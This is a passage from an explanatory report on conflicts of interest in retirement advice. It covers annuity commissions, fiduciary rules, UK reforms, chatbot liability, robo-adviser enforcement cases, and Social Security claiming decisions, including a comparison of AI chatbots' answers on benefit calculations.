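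Their argument about access to advice is stronger. Fiduciary duty brings compliance costs and a risk of lawsuits, so firms may stop serving small accounts. Moore (2020), in *Flawed Study Captures the Variable Annuity Industry's Attention*, says that most fiduciary advisers refuse clients with less than $250,000, while the average annuity sale is below $200,000. Moore runs a research firm that serves the annuity industry, and the two figures aren't comparable, because someone who spends $200,000 on an annuity usually has other savings. But a retiree with total savings of $80,000 may have few advisers to choose from.

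### What commissions and the 2016 rule did to annuity sales

Egan and colleagues studied 2,199 variable annuities from 98 insurers, with sales data from 2005 to mid-2020. They collected the commissions by hand from insurers' SEC filings. Commissions ranged from 0 percent to over 10 percent of the money invested and averaged about 6 percent. Buyers' expenses ranged from 0.25 to 4.20 percent a year.

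An extra percentage point of commission went with 18 percent more annuity sales, and a one-point cut in yearly expenses went with 42 percent more. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a broker gets the commission once and the buyer pays expenses every year. Egan and colleagues assumed that a buyer keeps the annuity for fifteen years, and they discounted later costs at 8 percent a year. On those assumptions, one point of yearly expenses costs the buyer 8.56 percent of the investment. Saving the buyer 1 percent of the investment therefore went with 42 ÷ 8.56, or 4.9 percent, more sales. Sales were 18 ÷ 4.9, or almost four, times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to buyers'.

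That ratio depends on the assumptions. It would be a little over two if buyers kept their annuities for only seven years, and nearly five if the discount rate were 4 percent. In an earlier draft, Egan and colleagues estimated it at five. Commissions outweigh buyers' costs in all these versions.

The researchers compared versions of the same annuity, in case better products both paid higher commissions and sold more on their merits. Across all these comparisons, higher commissions still went with higher sales. In 2012, for example, Prudential sold one annuity in two versions with the same funds and optional benefits. The version that paid a 5.5 percent commission brought in $3.18 billion in the last quarter of the year, and the version that paid 2 percent brought in $240 million. The low-commission version cost buyers 0.05 percentage points more a year, or about $50 on a $100,000 investment,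 but let them withdraw their money at any time, while the other locked it up for four years.

Brokers also tended to earn higher commissions on worse annuities, which had higher expenses and fewer and worse-performing funds. Brokerage firms tied to insurers with expensive annuities drew more customer complaints, which makes it less likely that customers got something useful for the higher price.

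The researchers also estimated how much weight brokers gave to their own pay. Before 2016, brokers behaved as if they would accept a $4.40 loss for the client in exchange for $1 more in commission. In the V + wC formula, that is a w of 4.4, far above the 0.6 at which the agent in the earlier example starts recommending the worse annuity. From 2016 on, the estimate was about 1.9, so brokers still gave more weight to a dollar of commission than to a dollar of the client's money.

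President Obama announced plans for the fiduciary rule in February 2015, and the Labor Department issued the final version in April 2016. From the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2016, sales of the most expensive 25 percent of variable annuities fell by 52 percent, while sales of the cheapest 25 percent fell by 9 percent. These declines came before the final rule, while firms were preparing for it. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78 percent of the firms questioned had begun planning or making changes.

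InvestmentNews' *Variable annuity sales drop to lowest level in 15 years* (2016) attributed the decline mainly to the rule and market volatility. Volatility could explain why people avoided variable annuities in general, but it does not easily explain why sales of expensive ones fell so much more than sales of cheap ones. Sales also remained more sensitive to expenses in 2019 and 2020, after the rule was gone.

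Some of the change might have happened without the rule, because average expenses were already falling before 2016. They dropped sharply in 2016 and 2017, but by early 2020 they were back near the level the earlier trend would have produced. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have sped up a change already under way.

### Testing the industry's criticism

Moore objects that variable annuity sales fell by 9 percent, not the 19 percent reported in the study. Moore's figure is the change from 2016 to 2017, while the study's is the change from the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2016. *Annuity Industry Estimates* (2016), from the insurance industry's research group LIMRA, reports an 18 percent fall between those two quarters. The earlier draft dated the decline to after the department issued the rule, which may have caused the confusion.

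Moore also argues that the rule distracted insurers from selling, so sales of every kind of annuity fell. That may have been true later, but LIMRA estimates that total annuity sales rose by 9 percent between the two quarters used to calculate the 52 percent figure. Sales of indexed annuities, whose returns depend on a market index but have a guaranteed minimum, rose by 35 percent.

A more serious objection is that insurers report the maximum commission they might pay, and the money goes to the brokerage firm, which passes on only part of it to the broker. Moore knew of no variable annuity that paid more than 8 percent. Egan and colleagues found that the maximum matched the contract in some cases where they could check. They argue that errors in the commission data would make their estimate too low, but concede in a footnote that the errors could push it either way. They still found that commissions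 drove sales when they used statistical methods designed to deal with such errors. The evidence that commissions drive sales is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the figure of four.

Moore also points out that independent brokers earn higher commissions partly because they pay for their own offices, staff and insurance, which insurers provide for brokers who work only for them. When the researchers separated the two groups, sales by the insurers' own brokers were about one and a half times as sensitive to buyers' expenses as sales by independent brokers. Independent brokers' costs may explain their higher commissions, but brokers with those costs have at least as much reason to prefer the product that pays more.

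The gain to buyers is harder to measure. Egan and colleagues estimate that the rule raised buyers' risk-adjusted returns by up to about 0.3 percentage points a year, or $600 a year on a $200,000 annuity. Their earlier draft estimated a gain of up to 0.92 points. Much of the gain came from people switching to indexed annuities, and the model treats all 317 indexed annuities on sale as identical.

Combined sales of variable and indexed annuities fell by about 5 percent, so some people may have ended up with no annuity. For their losses to cancel out everyone else's gains, their returns would have had to fall by 5.7 percentage points a year. The study found no sign that small investors lost access more than others, but its only evidence on this was each product's minimum purchase, which is a rough guide to who bought it.

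### What lasting fiduciary duties do

The 2016 rule never took full effect, so it provides little evidence about a duty that firms expect to last. State law is a better test, because courts in only some states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used these differences to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which begin paying an income later. They found that fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or $500 a year on $200,000, and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16 percent.

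The loss of firms could be good or bad for clients. A duty might add fixed costs, such as lawyers and compliance staff, that drive out small firms regardless of the quality of their advice. It might also make bad advice more expensive to give, because clients can sue over it, which would force firms that depend on it to improve or leave. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found evidence of both. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. Egan and colleagues describe a 2020 version of the study as finding no fall in sales and no strong evidence of the fixed-cost effect, so the published results give the industry's warning somewhat more support.

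The 16 percent figure refers to firms entering the market, not to advisers or clients, and the remaining firms may hire more people or take on more customers. Buyers still did better on average under the duty, but that average excludes anyone who wanted advice and could not get it.

### Britain's commission ban

Britain's Retail Distribution Review reforms took effect on December 31, 2012. Product companies could no longer pay commissions to people who advised on new investments, pensions or annuities. Advisers had to agree a charge with the client instead. They also had to pass harder exams, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the ban.

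The reforms seem to have reduced product bias. In a 2014 review for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or no commission rose. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. But some advisers raised their fees, so clients' total costs did not always fall.

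The evidence on access to advice is less encouraging. Britain had about 40,000 advisers at the end of 2011 and about 31,000 a year later, as some retired rather than take the exams and large banks withdrew from the business. A 2016 review by the FCA and the Treasury found that about two thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice, up from around 40 percent before the ban. The share of firms that required clients to have over £100,000 more than doubled between 2013 and 2015.

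A fixed fee of £1,500 is 0.3 percent of a £500,000 pension but 5 percent of a £30,000 one. Commissions hid the burden on small accounts by spreading the cost across everyone who bought a product. AI advisers could reduce that burden because one more conversation costs very little, which would weaken the main argument for keeping commissions. They would help only if they did not earn commissions themselves.

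The British ban also didn't cover annuities sold without advice, so firms could still take commissions on those sales. A company with an AI tool would have a reason to describe the tool's answers as information, even if customers treated them as advice.

In April 2026, Britain introduced targeted support, which lets regulated firms make suggestions to groups of customers in similar circumstances without giving each one full personal advice. It is meant for people the fee-based market does not serve. The European Union has been more lenient on commissions. In December 2025, its negotiators agreed on a package that keeps them legal in most cases but requires firms to show a benefit to the client, though the Netherlands has its own commission ban.

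### Who is liable when a chatbot advises

Lo argues that fiduciary duty means little for an AI system that cannot be punished. He told an audience at MIT that chatbots that give bad advice "will not go to prison." Woods also quotes him as saying that the principle of acting in the client's best interest "has no teeth" without accountability.

This is true of the software, but a company can be fined, sued or barred from the industry. If a registered adviser or broker uses AI to advise customers, the firm owes the same duties as it would if an employee gave the advice. A Canadian tribunal applied a similar principle in 2024 after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and made the airline pay. Lo's objection is stronger against a general chatbot, whose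 developer has accepted no duty to the user.

It is harder to say whether such a developer must register with the SEC. The Advisers Act applies to those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes genuine publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that gave every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that tells Paul what to do with his own account does not much resemble such a newsletter, but its developer can argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of giving advice. Even registration would leave advice on Social Security and fixed annuities uncovered.

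Paul could still sue for negligence or deceptive marketing. Suppose the chatbot told him that he could cancel his Social Security claim within three years. The limit is twelve months, so he could prove that the statement was false. He would also have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that he claimed because of the answer, and how much he lost. Even then, the terms of use might limit what he could recover. If the chatbot had only recommended claiming too early, his case would be much weaker, because such advice is hard to prove wrong.

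Agency law offers another route, because it imposes fiduciary duties on people who act on someone else's behalf. The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff argues that a financial adviser may be an agent regardless of how securities law classifies him. In *AI will revolutionise financial advice*, Solowey looks to agency law to work out the relationship between a client, a software provider and an AI adviser. Agency law fits an AI agent that files a claim or buys an annuity on Paul's instructions better than it fits a chatbot that only answers questions. The developer would still have to agree to act for him, and few are likely to do so without being paid for the risk.

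Even licensed firms can influence customers without making a recommendation that triggers these duties. A brokerage app might list its own annuity first or keep reminding a customer about it. The American College's *AI Financial Advice You Can Trust* (2026) summarizes a paper by Filabi, Duffy and Parrish that calls this "steering" and proposes classifying tools by how they influence investors.

The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 that would have covered such practices. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior, and to remove or neutralize any conflict of interest that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. Firms complained that the rule's definition of technology was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in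 June 2025. The rule would not have applied to a general chatbot whose developer was neither a broker nor an investment adviser.

In January 2026, Britain's FCA began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change financial services for consumers. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among its high-risk uses, but not investment advice. European firms licensed to give advice must still follow the usual conduct rules when they use AI.

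Imposing a full fiduciary duty on every chatbot that discusses money could repeat the access problem on a larger scale. Developers might block personal questions, and many retirees without a human adviser would lose the only individual help they get. A narrower duty could apply to companies that market a tool for personal financial advice, take payment from product sellers, or let their tool move a client's money. Paul could then still ask a general chatbot about his options, but he would have little legal protection if the answer was bad.

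## What early robo-advisers did well and where conflicts remained

American robo-advisers register as investment advisers, so they owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and most have no agents paid on commission. Their record gives some idea of how automated advice turns out when the law already requires loyalty. Most of the evidence dates from 2012 to 2019, before people could discuss their finances with language models.

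### How a robo-adviser works

*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes a process that is much the same at most services. Suppose a client opens an ordinary taxable account with $300,000. She fills in an online questionnaire about her age, goals, when she will need the money and how she would react to a large loss. The software turns her answers into a risk score, though these answers are an unreliable guide to how much risk she should take.

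The score determines which ready-made portfolio she gets. Firms usually design these portfolios with some version of mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The firm estimates each investment's average return, how widely that return varies, and how closely it moves with the returns of the others. The method then finds the mix with the highest expected return at each level of risk. Small errors in the estimates can produce portfolios concentrated in a few investments, so designers usually pull extreme estimates toward the average.

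Suppose her portfolio is 60 percent stock funds and 40 percent bond funds, or $180,000 and $120,000. If the stocks rise by 25 percent and the bonds stay flat, she will have $225,000 in stocks, which is 65 percent of the total. The software then sells $18,000 of stocks and buys bonds to get back to 60 percent. Vanguard rebalances like this when a client's mix differs from its target by 5 percent or more.

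The software can also sell investments at a loss to reduce her taxes, a practice called tax-loss harvesting. If a fund she bought for $20,000 falls to $15,000, the software sells it and buys a similar one. She can set the $5,000 loss against a $5,000 gain elsewhere, saving $750 at a tax rate of 15 percent. Much of this tax is only postponed, because the replacement fund has a lower purchase price and will show a larger gain when she sells it. If she buys the same fund or a nearly identical one within 30 days of the sale, tax authorities call it a wash sale, and she can't use the loss that year.

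Several of the firm's choices can affect its income. Feng and colleagues list offering its own funds, accepting payments for sending trades to particular firms, sharing revenue with affiliates, and using questionnaires that nudge clients toward premium services.

| What the firm decides | How it can profit | What the client can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Which funds to use | Choosing its own funds, or funds whose managers share fees with it | $600 a year if the funds cost an extra 0.2 percent on $300,000 |
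| How much cash to hold | Lending the cash through its own bank | The higher return on other investments |
| Where to send trades | Taking payment for the orders | A slightly worse price on each trade |
| Which level of service to suggest | Charging more for a premium version | Fees for help she does not need |
| What happens to new deposits and dividends by default | Leaving them in its own cash account | Returns on money that sits idle |

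A firm's own fund may still be the best choice for the client. Vanguard mostly uses its own index funds, which are among the cheapest on the market. Choosing an in-house fund hurts the client only when the firm passes over a better one.

### An Indian tool for people who pick stocks

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage launched in July 2015. The tool worked with individual stocks instead of funds. It loaded the client's existing holdings, could add up to 15 other heavily traded stocks, and applied mean-variance optimization to three years of daily prices. The client could then make all the recommended trades with one click. Users were 46 years old on average.

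Clients who had held only one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients who had held more than ten ended up with slightly fewer, traded more and earned no more than before.

A simple calculation shows why the first group had so much more to gain. If every stock has a volatility of 30 percent a year and the correlation between any two is 0.3, a portfolio split equally among n stocks has a volatility of 30 × √(0.3 + 0.7/n) percent. That is 30 percent for one stock, 24 for two, 18 for ten and 17 for twenty. Adding a second stock therefore lowers volatility by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for going from ten stocks to twenty.

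The tool was free, but the brokerage charged for trades. Average trading fees rose by 155 rupees a month, or about 15 percent, and only clients who were already diversified paid significantly more. The brokerage therefore earned its extra income from the clients who benefited least, and it had little financial reason to discourage them from using the tool. This doesn't show that it designed the tool to profit from them.

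The tool also reduced some common mistakes. Before using it, clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell a stock that had risen than one that had fallen, and that gap shrank by roughly 30 percent afterward. Their habit of buying stocks after several days of gains declined much less.

People who try a new tool may be about to change their investments anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed the call. Most of the results remained, but the average fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison also left out people who answered and declined, so the users may still have been keener to change their investments than those who missed the call. In the published version, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) still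 report that undiversified investors ended up with less volatility and better returns.

Few American retirees resemble a 46-year-old in India who picks stocks. The result applies best to people who retire with most of their savings in their former employer's stock, and it provides no evidence on how they should spend those savings.

### Vanguard's older clients

The best evidence on people near retirement comes from Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*. They studied 55,202 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard, signed up for its Personal Advisor Services between 2015 and 2017, and stayed for at least six months. The median client was 65 and had about $408,000 invested there. In this hybrid service, software built and managed the portfolio, but a human adviser explained the plan before the client accepted it.

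| Average client | One month before joining | Six months after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Fund holdings in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Fund holdings in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly fund expenses | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Rossi and Utkus measured the effect with the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's expected return above that of cash divided by its volatility. The average ratio rose 16 percent, from 0.329 to 0.382. It rose because volatility fell from 9.29 to 7.82 percent, while clients' expected return above cash fell slightly, from 3.22 to 3.03 percent a year.

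The worst portfolios improved most. At the 5th percentile the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.31, while at the 95th it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. Clients gained most if they had held few stocks, a lot of cash or few foreign investments. Someone who already owned a few broad index funds had little to gain and would still have paid for the service.

Vanguard charged most clients 0.30 percent a year, which was more than they saved on fund expenses. On $400,000, the average client's fund expenses fell from $920 to $400, but the advisory fee added $1,200, so total costs rose by $680. The study's expected returns come from how closely each investment follows the world stock market, so they don't reflect these costs. The Sharpe ratio improved by about 12 percent before costs and 4 or 5 percent after them, according to a rough calculation from the average returns and volatilities. Clients also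 saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450.

Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, because clients chose to join. But the software set clients' portfolios after they joined, so the new mix of funds is hard to attribute to anything else. The researchers could see only the money held at Vanguard, but the improvement was about as large among clients who seemed to keep nearly everything there. Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi was an unpaid consultant to the company.

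The findings are encouraging for people like Paul and Denise, who will soon have to sell investments to pay their bills and would benefit from a steadier portfolio. But the Sharpe ratio doesn't measure how long their money would last. The service also gave clients a cash flow forecast and a probability of meeting their goals. Rossi and Utkus acknowledge that this planning may have been valuable, but they did not measure its benefits.

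### Schwab's cash holdings

Vanguard's clients could see what they paid for advice. In 2015, Charles Schwab launched a competing service, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which charged no advisory fee. It put part of every client's money in cash, from 6 percent in the most aggressive portfolios to almost 30 percent in the most cautious. Retirees who asked for safety would therefore have tended to hold more cash.

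The SEC set out its case against Schwab in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab moved the cash in clients' robo-adviser portfolios to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between what borrowers paid and what clients received. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, but Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make." Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab also advertised that the service had no hidden fees.

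Suppose a retiree has $300,000 in such a service, including 10 percent in cash that she doesn't need. If the $30,000 would earn 4 percentage points more a year in other investments, the cash costs her $1,200 a year. That is 0.4 percent of her account, and more than the $900 that Vanguard's service would have charged her. Over ten years she would end up about $18,000 poorer, assuming that her other investments returned 5 percent a year and she withdrew nothing. If the alternative were short-term bonds that paid only 1.5 points more than cash, the yearly cost would be $450. The bank would earn $750 a year if it lent the money at 2.5 points more than it paid her.

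Some retirees do need cash. If Paul and Denise withdrew $60,000 a year while they delayed Social Security, they could sensibly keep several months' spending in cash to protect it from a market fall. But an adviser acting in their interest would base the amount on their bills rather than the bank's income.

Schwab's subsidiaries settled for $187 million, intended for harmed clients, without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was repayment of profits with interest, and the other $135 million was a penalty. The SEC's complaint concerned what Schwab told clients, so the settlement did not stop other firms from earning money on clients' cash if they disclosed it. Schwab now tells prospective clients that it earns income from the cash allocation, but they still have to work out what the cash will cost them.

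### Software that did not work as described

Two other SEC cases involved tax-loss harvesting. From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts for transactions that might trigger a wash sale. Its software did not do this, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). At least 31 percent of the accounts in the tax-loss harvesting program had wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3 percent of the losses Wealthfront harvested for clients from 2014 to 2016. Most clients therefore lost little, and the penalty was $250,000.

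Wealthfront had also paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring new clients, based on how much those clients deposited, without making the required disclosures. So even a service without a sales force paid a form of commission, and readers may have taken the bloggers for independent reviewers. The SEC's first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers were against Wealthfront and Hedgeable, a much smaller firm that had advertised its performance using less than 4 percent of its client accounts, which had done better than average (SEC, 2018).

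Betterment's failures lasted longer than necessary because the company did not correct its description of its tax-loss harvesting. It had promised to check accounts for losses every day but switched to every other day in January 2016. Some of its materials still said daily until April 2019, according to the SEC's order. Betterment also did not disclose a programming constraint, and two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting some clients' losses. SEC (2023) put the combined loss at about $4 million in tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts. Betterment agreed to a $9 million penalty, to be distributed to the clients, without admitting or denying the findings.

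The average loss was small, but some clients lost much more. The less frequent checks cost about 25,000 accounts $1.9 million, an average of $76 each, according to the trade publication Financial Planning. The coding errors cost roughly 700 accounts another $1 million, an average of more than $1,400 each. PLANADVISER reported that Betterment said the problems affected less than 1 percent of the losses it had harvested and that it expected a median payout below $100.

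None of this would have harmed Paul and Denise directly, because all their savings are in retirement accounts, where tax-loss harvesting has no use. But similar errors could occur in software that plans withdrawals. A coding error affects every client in the same tax position, whereas a human adviser might forget the position of only one. Betterment's clients had little chance of noticing its failures, since a missed tax saving doesn't appear on a statement. The SEC uncovered them after a routine examination of the firm. One advantage of fixed rules is that examiners could compare the code with the marketing.

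### Why most services were built for saving

Feng and colleagues explain that firms designed robo-advisers for efficient, low-cost investment management, not for long-term planning. The early customers help explain this choice. In 2017, Betterment had about $12 billion from 306,000 customers, an average of roughly $39,000 each, and Wealthfront had about $9 billion from 171,000, an average of roughly $53,000, according to figures that D'Acunto and colleagues took from regulatory filings. Many of these accounts were too small to interest a traditional adviser, and a questionnaire about goals and risk covered much of what their owners needed.

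Saving is also easier to automate than withdrawing. A 35-year-old who puts $500 a month into a diversified portfolio can leave it alone for decades and can usually correct a mistake in one year's mix of funds. Retirees need to decide which account to draw on first, how much tax they will owe, and how much to keep for a surviving spouse or a nursing home. A firm that charges an asset-based fee has less reason to develop a good withdrawal tool.

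Some services helped with withdrawals. Betterment introduced a tool in 2014 that suggested how much a retiree could safely take out and adjusted the amount over time. Schwab added Intelligent Income in 2020, which estimated a sustainable monthly payment and drew it from a client's taxable and retirement accounts in an order meant to limit taxes. These tools helped retirees draw a regular income from their portfolios, but unlike annuity payments, that income could run out. Clients also had to work out for themselves when to claim Social Security.

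### Robo-advisers by 2026

The market has changed since these studies. Empower, a retirement plan company, bought Personal Capital in 2020. In 2024, JPMorgan Chase closed its robo-adviser and Goldman Sachs transferred its digital investment accounts to Betterment. Wealthfront went public in December 2025. Vanguard has separated its software-only service, Digital Advisor, from Personal Advisor, which adds unlimited consultations with a human, so its digital clients now get a somewhat different service from the one Rossi and Utkus studied.

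Many services have also added AI. Feng and colleagues distinguish analytical AI, which forecasts risk and adjusts portfolios, from generative AI, which is used to talk with clients and explain the results. A firm can keep its old portfolio rules and add a language model for clients to talk to. A client can then ask why she has so much cash, which she couldn't do with a questionnaire. But the firm that profits from the cash also writes the model's instructions.

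## Advice on when to claim Social Security

Unlike most robo-advisers, a chatbot will talk to anyone about when to claim Social Security. The basic calculations take a few minutes, but an adviser also has to weigh factors not included in them.

### What waiting adds to the check

The Social Security Administration bases a worker's full benefit on their 35 highest-paid years, after adjusting earlier pay for wage growth. Anyone born in 1960 or later gets the full benefit by claiming at 67. Claiming earlier reduces it by 5/9 of 1 percent for each of the first 36 months before 67 and by 5/12 of 1 percent for each further month. Someone who claims at 62 therefore gets 70 percent of the full benefit. Each month of waiting past 67 adds 2/3 of 1 percent, until the benefit reaches 124 percent of the full amount at 70.

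Suppose a single woman has a full benefit of $2,000 a month. She would get $1,400 a month if she claimed at 62 or $2,480 if she claimed at 70, in today's money. By waiting eight years, she gives up 96 checks of $1,400, or $134,400. She then gets $1,080 more each month, so ignoring interest, she catches up after about 124 months, when she is about 80 years and five months old.

Language models learn from published articles, and some of these give the wrong break-even age. An article in the Miami Herald gives 82 years and six months for this comparison, but that is the break-even age between claiming at 67 and claiming at 70.

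### Why the break-even age misleads

A break-even age treats the decision as a bet on when she will die. Waiting will have cost her $69,600 if she dies at 75 and brought her an extra $189,600 if she lives to 95. The loss at 75 matters, especially if she cut back in her sixties or wanted to leave money to her children. But at 95 she may have spent her savings, and the larger check could be most of what she lives on. Waiting is partly insurance against a long life, and people don't judge fire insurance by whether they expect a fire. Jason Fichtner, a former chief economist at the SSA, told the Miami Herald that break-even analysis is "the wrong framing."

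For a couple, the calculation has to cover both lifetimes. By waiting until 70, Paul would give up about $116,000 in checks in return for roughly $800 more a month. Suppose he dies at 75 and Denise, who is two years younger, lives to 95. As his widow, she receives his benefit in place of her own. Even with Paul's early death, the extra $800 a month would continue for 27 years in total and add up to nearly $260,000, more than twice what he gave up by waiting.

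Denise has less reason to wait, because any increase in her own smaller benefit lasts only while she and Paul are both alive. The higher earner in a couple therefore often does best to delay while the lower earner claims sooner. The rules also limit how much a very early claim reduces the survivor's benefit. If Paul had claimed at 62 and received 70 percent of his full benefit, Denise could still have received 82.5 percent of his full benefit as a widow, if she waited until her own full retirement age for survivors to claim it.

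### How much people gain by waiting

In *How Much Lifetime Social Security Benefits Are Americans Leaving on the Table?*, Altig, Kotlikoff and Ye (2022) estimated what households lose by claiming too early. They took households from a 2019 Federal Reserve survey, predicted when each worker would retire, and assumed that people claim when they retire, or at 62 if they stop work sooner. A program then searched for the legal claiming strategy with the highest lifetime benefits and calculated how much more each household could spend under it, after taxes and any lost government aid.

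More than 90 percent of workers aged 45 to 62 did best by waiting until 70 to claim Social Security, but only about 10 percent seemed likely to do so. The median household stood to gain $182,370, or about 10 percent of its remaining lifetime spending. That figure depends heavily on how long people live and the interest they could earn.

| Everyone lives to | Interest above inflation | Median gain, households aged 45 to 62 |
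|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | $182,370 |
| 100 | 2% | $99,797 |
| 90 | 0.5% | $94,352 |
| 85 | 0.5% | $46,186 |
| 80 | 0.5% | $9,607 |

Altig and colleagues defend using age 100 with the economist Menahem Yaari's argument that people must budget for the longest life they might have because they can't know when they will die. That is a good reason to make sure the money would last, but using age 100 is a poor way to measure what a typical household loses, since only about 2 percent of Americans live past 100, according to the study.

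The researchers also calculated the gains using assumptions close to Social Security's own, averaging over possible lifespans and setting interest at 2.3 percent above inflation. If every household chose the best strategy, total benefits would rise by 6 percent, or $3.4 trillion. That averages about $27,000 for each of the 127 million households in the calculation, although many were already too old to gain. Waiting still pays on average, but $182,370 is closer to what it is worth to someone who lives to 100. Kotlikoff owns a company that sells claiming software, and the study used its program.

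### Good reasons to claim early

The clearest reason to claim early is a serious illness, at least for a single person. A more common reason is a lack of cash. In the study's poorest fifth of households, the median gain from waiting was 15.9 percent of lifetime spending, compared with 1.9 percent in the richest fifth. But 95.5 percent of the poor households that stood to gain would have had to live on less for a time, because they could not borrow against their later benefits.

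Waiting to claim can reduce how much a poor person is able to spend over a lifetime. A single worker in the study, aged 51 and earning $3,319 a year, could have added $84,267 to lifetime Social Security benefits by waiting until 70. But the larger checks would have reduced food, housing and income aid so much that total lifetime spending would have fallen by $11,487.

Higher interest rates also weaken the case for delay. In the $2,000 example, interest of 2 percent above inflation moves the break-even age from about 80 to nearly 83, 4 percent moves it to about 86.5, and 6 percent moves it to 95. According to the study, a man who was 62 in 2022 could expect to live to 83.5 and a woman to 86.4. Someone who would have to carry a credit card balance at 20 percent to wait would never catch up. Others prefer to have the money while they are fit enough to enjoy it, and an adviser should respect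 that preference once the client understands the cost.

Many people worry most about benefit cuts. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the retirement fund can pay full benefits until 2032, and The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) puts the date in the fourth quarter. Unless Congress acts, benefits would then fall to 78 percent of the full amount. A chatbot might instead give 2034 and 83 percent, but those figures assume that the retirement and disability funds are combined, which would require a change in the law.

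Suppose the woman with the $2,000 benefit turns 62 at the start of 2027 and everyone's benefits are cut by 22 percent six years later. After the cut, her monthly benefit would be $1,092 if she had claimed at 62, or $1,934 if she waited until 70. The break-even age rises to about 82 years and seven months, because claiming at 62 gives her six years of checks before the cut. This modestly favors claiming early, but doing so would still leave her with the smaller benefit if she lives to 95.

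### How wording changes the choice

An adviser can influence people's decisions without changing any of these numbers. In *Framing Effects and Expected Social Security Claiming Behavior*, Brown, Kapteyn and Mitchell (2011) showed American adults their projected monthly benefits alongside one of ten explanations. Each person was due to see six of the ten, in random order, over three sessions at least two weeks apart. After each one, they used a slider to pick the age at which they expected to claim.

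People chose to claim at an average age of just under 67 after a neutral explanation, and at 65 and eight months after one built around the break-even age. The gap of about 15 months held up when the researchers compared each person's own answers. Someone with a full benefit of $2,000 a month who claims 15 months earlier gets 15 more checks, but about $167 a month less for life. SSA staff used break-even explanations for decades until 2008, and as late as 2007 a training manual described people who chose a later start as forfeiting benefits.

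Other changes had smaller effects. People planned to claim two or three months later when the text presented waiting as a gain than when it presented early claiming as a loss. They also chose later ages when the explanation started from age 66 or 70 instead of 62. Break-even wording shifted women's planned claiming age about six months more than men's, and shifted it about four and a half months more for people with credit card debt than for those without it. *Framing and Claiming* (2016), the published version of the study, also reports that framing has a larger effect on people with less financial knowledge.

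These were people's intentions rather than their actual claiming decisions. But in a long-running survey of older Americans, Brown and colleagues found that people's earlier predictions about claiming were fairly closely related to whether they had claimed by a given date.

A chatbot also has to frame the decision, and it can do so differently for each user. Someone who asks how long she must live for waiting to pay off is asking for a break-even age and will probably get one. Outsiders could read the SSA's manual and object to it, but they cannot read millions of private conversations. A firm that charges a fee based on assets earns less when clients spend savings in order to delay claiming. It could instruct its model to lead with the break-even age, and everything the model said might still be true.

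Advice can also push people to delay claiming. Sprick, in *The Significance of Choice Architecture in Social Security Benefit Claiming Decisions*, recommends giving people a checklist of reasons to delay, and an annuity-industry group published that advice. No presentation is neutral, since even a table of ages has to list one first. A reasonable default would show the monthly amounts at 62, 67 and 70 together, describe both an early death and a very long life, and give the break-even age to anyone who asks.

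### Tests of AI on claiming questions

Good tests of AI advice on when to claim are lacking. Choukhmane and colleagues tested advice on spending, saving and investing, but not on claiming. The most direct test is in Kotlikoff's *Beware of AI's Social Security "Advice"*. He gave three invented cases to Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity and compared their answers with those of his company's $49 program. He does not give the model versions or report every system's answer to every case.

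| Question | Kotlikoff's program | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| What are Allen's lifetime benefits worth today if he claims at 62 and lives to 100? | $532,000 | Gemini: $485,000 |
| How much would four years in a $150,000 job add to Jane's lifetime benefits? | $168,425 | ChatGPT: $20,000 to $35,000; Perplexity: $114,000; Claude: $184,000 |
| How much would James's family gain from the best strategy, compared with his waiting until 70? | $124,244 | Claude: $89,751; Perplexity: $263,527 |

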